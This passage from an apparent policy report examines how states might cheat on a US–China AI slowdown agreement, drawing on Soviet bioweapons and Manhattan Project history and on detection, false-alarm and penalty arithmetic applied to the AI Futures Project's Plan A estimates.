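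The belief was hard to disprove. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas writes that Soviet officials said the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. A tour of a closed laboratory could not refute that claim.

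American openness may have added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article about weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would almost always have signalled official approval, so Soviet officers were likely to assume the American article had official approval too. Zilinskas assumes the article reached Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme, but has no document to prove it.

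The United States also deliberately encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. Leitenberg writes that after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000), by a former intelligence analyst, considers whether the deception was too clever.

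There is no direct evidence that the deception influenced the expansion, although the timing is suspicious, since the Central Committee approved the expansion within months of the operation's end. Leitenberg obtained Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and none of them mention the American messages. He also interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior managers of the weapons programme, and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. The 2012 history he wrote with Zilinskas is less definite, holding that the deception may have reinforced a belief Moscow already had, according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

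Both judgements are uncertain. Papers written 15 years later are weak evidence of what leaders had read in 1971, and the records of the decision are still secret. The weapons scientists who gave interviews had lacked the clearances to know how the leadership made that decision. The evidence is strong enough to reject a confident claim that American deception caused the Soviet programme, but not to rule out a smaller effect.

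### Cause or excuse

Soviet suspicion seems to have been mostly an excuse, at least among top officials. The Soviet Union had started its first biological weapons programme in 1928, long before the United States had one. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen reports showing that the Americans had stopped. Soviet agents found no secret American programme between 1971 and 1992, though they presumably had strong reasons to look.

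The programme's sponsors had their own motives. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. Colleagues credited him with saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed believed he was the one who had persuaded the leadership. Smirnov had to defend his programme against officers who thought it useless compared with nuclear weapons.

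Zilinskas also reconstructs a military argument based on surprise, in which the new weapons would give the Soviet Union an advantage because its enemies would not know about them and could not defend themselves. This argument would have been stronger if the Americans were telling the truth about having given up their own research, because an enemy that had done so would be easier to surprise than one with a secret programme.

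Yet an excuse can still affect a decision. Garthoff found an index entry for a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match an extensive American programme, which did exist at the time. After 1969 officials could keep citing a threat that had recently been real. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told doubtful generals that the United States had only hidden its work, and that they would have found this hard to dispute. If so, suspicion helped a faction win an argument it might otherwise have lost. In May 1990 the party secretary for the arms industry described the Soviet programme to Gorbachev in a memorandum and added that the Americans were doing it too.

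For an AI agreement, this means b is not always an honest estimate, because the officials who tell a leader what the rival is doing may run the laboratory that would get the money for a covert project. A leader could reduce this problem by taking advice on the rival's compliance from people with no stake in the answer, but the Soviet programme was so secret that hardly any such people knew it existed.

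But the case is a poor test of the suspicion condition. The convention had no inspections, so the chance of timely detection was probably well below the 32% needed, under Gan's payoffs, to deter even a government that trusts its rival. The Soviet Union could therefore have had good reason to cheat even if it believed the United States was complying.

### The Manhattan Project

Fear of a rival had a clearer effect on the American project to build an atomic bomb, though no agreement forbade building one. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had taken over in Czechoslovakia. Many scientists who later joined the project were refugees who feared a German bomb.

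The Allies' fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. Germany had decided by 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme during the war. The Allies had no firm proof of this until late November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found the papers of a leading German physicist in newly liberated Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was far from building a bomb.

The Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he thought the reason for the work no longer applied, but hardly anyone followed him. By then the United States had built enormous factories and employed more than 100,000 people on the project. It was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

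A government that starts a weapons project out of suspicion may therefore continue it even after learning that the suspicion was wrong. Once it has paid for the factories, it can find other uses for the weapon, and the people who built the factories will want to finish the project. This is another reason for inspections to begin as soon as an AI agreement does. Early evidence that a rival is not cheating could keep a government from starting a covert project, but two years later the government might take the same evidence only as a sign that it was winning.

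The two cases differ in how sincerely people believed their rival was building weapons. Roosevelt's scientists really feared Germany's atomic bomb program, though they overestimated it, whereas the Soviet leadership may have known that the United States had ended its biological weapons program. Inspections could have reassured the scientists. They would have had little effect on a leadership that wanted the weapons anyway, except by making the weapons harder to hide.

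### American and Chinese suspicions about AI

Some American analysts already treat Chinese cheating as certain. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China favours AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. They also think China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up, because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

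Dodge and Hochberg cite no evidence of such a plan. They rely on a general charge that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids the obligations, and on comparisons to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. This history is a fair warning that some governments cheat, but it does not establish what Chinese leaders intend now. The main lesson of the German case is that enforcers may fail to act on violations that inspectors have found.

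Dodge and Hochberg's argument about incentives is stronger. Gan's formulas also make cheating more tempting for a country that expects less than half of the control in an open race. But being tempted to cheat is very different from being set on it, because inspections could outweigh the temptation. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. (They say that the AI system Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.) Their example shows why limits on how people use a model would be hard to check, but checking limits on chips and data centres doesn't require knowing what each model is doing.

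An American president who accepted their view would set b at 100%. The left side of the suspicion condition would then be zero, so compliance would be as good as cheating only if detection were certain. The United States would have reason to cheat or to refuse the agreement, even if China had meant to keep it.

Chinese officials distrust Washington as well. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chips contained back doors. American legislators had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which is also one way to verify an AI agreement. Nvidia denied the claims, but a government that suspects American chips of containing back doors may not trust them to verify an agreement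 impartially.

China has also accused the United States of hiding biological weapons work. In 2022 its foreign ministry demanded explanations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and complained that the United States had blocked a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States did reject a draft verification protocol in 2001, but it denies that the laboratories made weapons. American government reports have also raised doubts about China's compliance. The convention was signed half a century ago and still has no inspections, so the two governments can continue to accuse each other of violating it.

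Official accusations are partly propaganda, so the private views of officials would be better evidence. In 2012 the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal and the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi each described how his own country's leaders saw the other country. Wang reported a widespread belief in Beijing that the United States ultimately aimed to preserve its dominance and hold China back. Lieberthal reported American worries that Chinese officials saw relations as a long contest that only one side could win. These accounts suggest that the distrust is sincere, but they are old and concern general intentions. Someone who believes a rival is hostile may still expect it to keep an agreement that serves its interests.

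### Clearing the innocent and catching the guilty

Inspections that deter cheating may do little to convince a rival that an honest state is complying. Suppose a country has 100 data centres, any one of which could hide a forbidden project, and inspectors check 40 of them at random. A cheater has a 40% chance of being caught, which is enough to deter it under Gan's payoffs. But if the rival initially thought there was a 50% chance that the country was cheating, a clean report lowers that only to 37.5%, because inspectors would miss a real project 60% of the time.

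Even this small improvement can matter. At a 40% chance of detection, a government complies if its suspicion is no higher than 43%, so the clean report would be just enough to make the rival comply again. Reducing the rival's suspicion to 5% would require inspectors to check 95 of the 100 sites. Six clean rounds of 40 sites each would achieve the same if the rounds were independent, but they would not be if the rival suspected an undeclared data centre, because inspectors would never sample that site.

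One discovery can prove that a state cheated, but proving its innocence requires an account of everything it could have used to cheat. Iraq could not give a full account in 2003, partly because it had destroyed its banned weapons without keeping complete records. Under an AI agreement, a government could help prove its compliance by recording every advanced chip from the factory onwards and letting inspectors check those records against the chips in use. Surprise visits are good for catching cheating, but continuous monitoring is better for reassurance because it leaves no gaps between visits.

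Visiting a rival's site can change an individual's mind about whether the rival is cheating. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, visited the former American weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland in December 1991, and later said it convinced him that the Americans had no offensive programme. The Los Angeles Times article raises doubts about his reliability on other matters. The visit did not lead his government to open its own military laboratories. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits in 1992, but these broke down within a few years, after Russian negotiators demanded detailed rules in advance and access to American military laboratories overseas.

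Inspectors can also accuse an honest state. Gan's model rules this out by assuming that every finding is truthful. Suppose that 5% of governments are cheating, and that inspectors detect 60% of cheats but also wrongly accuse 10% of honest governments. Among 1,000 governments, they would accuse 30 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 24% of the accusations would be correct, but an accusation would still raise a rival's estimate of the chance that the accused government is cheating from 5% to 24%.

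A second, independent check would raise the estimated probability of cheating to 65% if it also found a violation. If it found nothing, the probability would fall only to about 12%, still more than twice its original level, because the inspectors might have missed something. A false alarm can therefore leave some distrust even after an honest government has cooperated fully.

A false alarm does more damage if the accused government's rival reacts before anyone has checked it. If a false alarm restarts the race, a 10% chance of one reduces the value of complying in Gan's example from 2.5 to 2.35 and raises the deterrence threshold from 32% to 39%. If the 10% chance recurs every year, an honest government has a 41% chance of being falsely accused at least once during a five-year pause.

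Mistaken accusations also make correct ones less believable. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons, known as "yellow rain", for use in South-East Asia. Scientists later identified many of the samples as bee droppings, and the Soviet biological weapons programme does not appear to have produced such poisons. American suspicions about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk were right, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, plausible until investigators visited the city in 1992. The Soviet Union had itself made false accusations for decades, including a fabricated charge that the United States used germ weapons in the Korean War.

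Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Suppose this cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% but also cut the chance of catching a cheat from 60% to 40%. With Gan's payoffs, the stricter standard would still deter cheating and would end agreements by mistake far less often. If control is worth 10 instead of 4, however, deterrence requires about a 54% chance of detection, so the stricter standard fails. The looser standard still deters cheating, but only just, because its false alarms raise the required chance of detection to about 58%. An agreement may therefore have to withstand more false accusations when the prize looks more valuable.

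## Expert estimates for an agreement between the United States and China

No government has yet signed a treaty limiting frontier AI, so any estimate of the chance that cheating would succeed is a judgement. The most detailed estimates concern Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown. The group's launch post, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". One member told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

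The estimates therefore assume that the two governments have already made a deal, which the forecasters think unlikely. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual forecasters put the chance of Plan A happening at 3–15%.

| Estimate | Who made it and how | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese covert project obtains 0.1–1.4% of world AI computing capacity | A team member's model of diverted chips | Both governments are competent, and China starts a year before the deal |
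| A covert project has less than a 10% chance of winning | The scenario's authors, for one branch of the story | A project of the size described in that branch |
| A covert project has about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal | One author's overall judgement | Plan A is in force |
| The deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading within ten years | A co-author's study of how deals decline | Plan A is in force |

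(The calculations in this section are this report's own arithmetic unless a source is named beside them.)

### How large a hidden project could be

Under Plan A, the two governments would trace existing AI chips, move them to data centres open to each other's auditors, and control the supply of new ones. The median estimate of what China could keep back at the start without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation is about 0.5%, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.1–1.4%. These figures measure the size of a hidden project, not the probability of detecting it, and they don't account for the chance that someone finds it later.

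A small share of the world's computing capacity can still be a lot of hardware. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, out of 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That many H100s would cost about $16 billion at the 2025 price. About half the world total would be used for legal AI research, which would have about 200 times as much computing power as the covert project.

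The forecasters expect a covert project to be slow mainly because it would have such a small share of the world's chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The deal is meant to finish its work in about a decade, so if safety research took five years longer than planned, a covert project might have time to gain that advantage.

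The estimate also depends on how much a covert project could learn from research allowed under the deal. Plan A would require companies to publish their training code and algorithms. One author estimates that a covert project could then use 38% of the progress made under the deal. The author's estimate falls to 24% if only selected auditors see the research and publish redacted findings, and to 7% under strict secrecy. But strict secrecy would stop outsiders from checking whether the permitted AI systems were safe. The same author estimates that the wider world would get 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions with full publication, 40% with redacted findings and none under strict secrecy.

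These numbers shouldn't be applied to a stricter treaty. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would add little to a country's strength if the legal stock ran to hundreds of millions, but it could matter a great deal if everyone else had dismantled theirs. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* suggests developing alternatives, including limits on each country's chips, and each alternative would need its own estimate.

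### What a 10% chance of success implies

The estimate of less than 10% is the most useful for assessing deterrence because it applies to a covert project that someone has started. According to the scenario, as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, such a project has a less than 10% chance "in this particular scenario" of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. The scenario concludes that a covert project would not be worth starting.

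Their conclusion depends on the penalty. Suppose the project wins the prize G 10% of the time and otherwise suffers the penalty L. Cheating is no better than complying when

0.1G − 0.9L ≤ 0, or L ≥ G/9

A prize of 100 therefore requires a penalty of about 11. With a penalty of only 5, the project would be worth 5.5 on average, and a risk-neutral government would start it despite a 90% chance of failure.

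Even a penalty one ninth the size of the prize can be enormous. If a government valued dominance nine times as much as keeping its country, only a penalty as bad as losing the country would deter it. Sanctions might deter a government that valued dominance much less.

The calculation also assumes that every failed project is punished. Some might go unpunished because they stay hidden but progress too slowly to win. If the other parties caught the project 50% of the time, it won 10% of the time and it failed unnoticed the other 40%, the penalty would have to be one fifth of the prize. The scenario's figure combines secrecy with speed, so it is not enough to determine which of these penalties is right.

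The author who made the 20% estimate also gives a 95% chance of a "great future" after ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% after a crude slowdown of the same length, and 20% with no slowdown. If discovery ended a well-executed deal, a cheater who accepted these figures would lose 75 percentage points of that chance. With a 10% chance of success, cheating would be worthwhile only if the prize were worth more than 6.75 times as much as a guaranteed great future. Under the crude slowdown, the threshold would be 2.7 times.

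A better agreement is therefore less tempting to cheat on, at least for someone who shares the author's fear of a race. No evidence shows that leaders in Beijing or Washington share that fear.

### Why the 20% figure cannot set the penalty

The 20% estimate is the overall chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, and it accounts for the possibility that nobody tries. If there is only one possible cheater, it equals the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. It therefore shouldn't be put directly into the same formula, which would give a penalty of one quarter of the prize.

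| Chance of an attempt | Implied chance that it succeeds | Penalty needed, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 25% | 80% | 400% |

The author suggests that the chance that either side would attempt a significant covert project may be low. On this simple reading, the lower that chance is, the more dangerous each attempt must be. Using the figure to set a penalty would also be circular, because any estimate of whether a government will cheat already depends on a guess about how well the penalty deters it.

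Even if an attempt were certain, 20% would be twice the scenario's upper limit of 10%. The two figures can be reconciled because they measure different things. The 20% covers more than one possible cheater, and it also counts projects that are only on track to overtake the deal and force the others to react. The 10% applies to a branch in which the covert project has about 0.25% of world capacity, half the median estimate. The forecasters also say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

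### The risk that the deal ends anyway

The expert who gave the 20% estimate considers a breakdown of the deal a greater danger than a covert project, because they think a breakdown is more than twice as likely as a successful covert project and expect its outcome to be only slightly better. A 50% chance over ten years equals a steady risk of about 7% a year. Friedman reports that the project's own figure for collapse or serious impairment is roughly 48%.

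The history of arms control makes a figure of this size plausible but does not confirm it. Alexander mentions the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades, and the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years. Because these agreements lasted such different lengths of time, an estimate based on them still involves a lot of judgement.

If the whole 50% risk were of a return to racing soon, the deterrence threshold in Gan's example would rise from 32% to 66%, because a cheater would have less to lose. The true effect should be smaller, since the risk is spread over a decade and includes the chance that the deal weakens without ending.

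A government that expects the deal to break down also has a reason to hide chips, even if it doesn't plan to use them while the deal lasts. Under Plan A, a breakdown would destroy the newest data centres and leave each side with an agreed reserve. If the reserves added up to a tenth of the world's capacity before the deal, a hidden stock of 0.5% of that capacity would equal 5% of the combined reserves. This would not guarantee victory, but a frightened government might want it as insurance. A penalty designed to make a bid for dominance unprofitable might not deter such a government.

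### Cheating while the rival slows down

The reader who quoted the 10% figure objected that China could gain even if its covert project failed. Signing Plan A would slow American progress, so signing and cheating would be "a win for China no matter the outcome".

The objection is stronger as a warning about why a country might sign than as an argument that it would cheat, because China would also get the American slowdown if it complied. Suppose the slowdown is worth 20 to China, and a covert project has a 10% chance of winning a further 100 but brings a penalty of 15 if it fails. Compared with having no deal, complying is worth 20, and signing and cheating is worth an expected 20 + (0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × 15) = 16.5. China would therefore gain by signing even if it planned to cheat, but it would gain more by complying.

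If the United States speeds up again as soon as it discovers the violation, the cheater also loses the rest of the slowdown, which adds to its penalty. The objection is stronger if most of the slowdown's benefit comes early. A country that used the first three years to catch up might have little left to lose in the fourth. Plan A is vulnerable to this because publishing research lets a country that is behind catch up quickly, and nobody can take the knowledge back.

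### Why the leader may refuse inspections

The country that is ahead would give up the most under such an arrangement. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, acknowledges that full publication would require the United States to surrender much of its lead over China. Friedman sees this as a basic flaw in Plan A. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these concessions are the most likely to make a deal unacceptable to the United States. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to China. He argues that verification cannot produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

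In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) finds a similar problem in a much weaker agreement, which would only require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. Such an agreement makes sense if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting one, because each gains some protection from surprise. But if a large enough lead would bring a durable, decisive advantage, the leader would have no incentive to accept monitoring, because early warning would help the laggard respond.

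The government that believes most strongly in decisive strategic advantage values the prize most, so deterring it from cheating requires the highest probability of timely detection. If it also expects to win the race, it has the least reason to admit the inspectors who could provide that detection. It may never join an agreement, in which case penalties for breaking one can't deter it.

The leader could change its mind if it feared losing control of AI or doubted that its lead would last. Plan A avoids the problem mainly by assumption. Alexander explains that the scenario makes America wise and far-sighted "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably.

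The case for China's consent is stronger, but it depends on China expecting to lose the AI race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and argues that Chinese leaders are unlikely to see such a gap as a threat of imminent domination. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other fields, so its leaders may feel confident enough to refuse an extremely intrusive deal. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more. In general, the author wrote, the party that is falling behind has more reason to want one. That is probably true, but it leaves open how to persuade the party that is ahead.

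### Whether inspectors could find a violation

Two technical reports from July 2025 are fairly optimistic about detection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. For some agreements, they would first have to install new equipment in and around data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. If one fails, another may still reveal the violation. They caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

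Both reports mainly concern what inspectors could achieve after more research and investment. They are good evidence that verification is possible, but they do not provide the probability of timely detection needed to apply the deterrence threshold. Friedman writes that the AI Futures Project's assessment lists essential systems that do not exist and core work that is behind schedule or has not started. The project's scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. The AI Futures Project is very confident that no covert project would remain by 2040, partly because it expects technology such as reliable lie detectors. But a government deciding whether to cheat in 2030 would face only the inspection methods available at that time.

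Growth in the world's computing power makes hidden chips harder to rule out. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 chips when the world has 200 million, inspectors must account for 99.75% of them. With two billion chips, they would have to account for 99.975%. Plan A favours such growth because computing power is easier to guard than algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that if researchers found an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, both governments might be able to run it in secret, and the deal would then survive only if each feared the system enough not to run it.

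To make detection timely, Daley recommends monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

Governments must then decide how much uncertainty they can accept, and technical experts cannot make that decision for them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI to worsen the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because limited access leaves doubt, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access.

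### Evidence that leaders explain away

Iklé's warning that governments may prefer to ignore a violation applies to Plan A too. An official could dismiss a discrepancy in the chip records as an accounting error, particularly if admitting a violation meant losing valuable data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects, much as Wildeford did to MAIM, that AI offers no signal as clear as a missile launch. Experts often disagree, so the warning might be a disputed judgement. A government could miss a real violation, or use a doubtful one as an excuse to destroy its rival's computing capacity.

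Deterring cheating can require a much larger penalty if leaders explain away the evidence that inspectors find. Suppose inspectors would find enough evidence to stop a covert project 90% of the time, but leaders explain it away in a third of those cases and the project then succeeds. The chance of stopping the project falls from 90% to 60%, and the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from one ninth of the prize to two thirds.

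Daley's agreement would require the parties to define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. Plan A leaves more to negotiation. In one episode, Chinese and American regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban. The critical essay objects that governments would want to know how they would settle such disputes before letting each other gain the power to damage their economies. The author who replied defends the loose design as better than the status quo, but offers to adopt a more specific procedure if someone proposes one that works.
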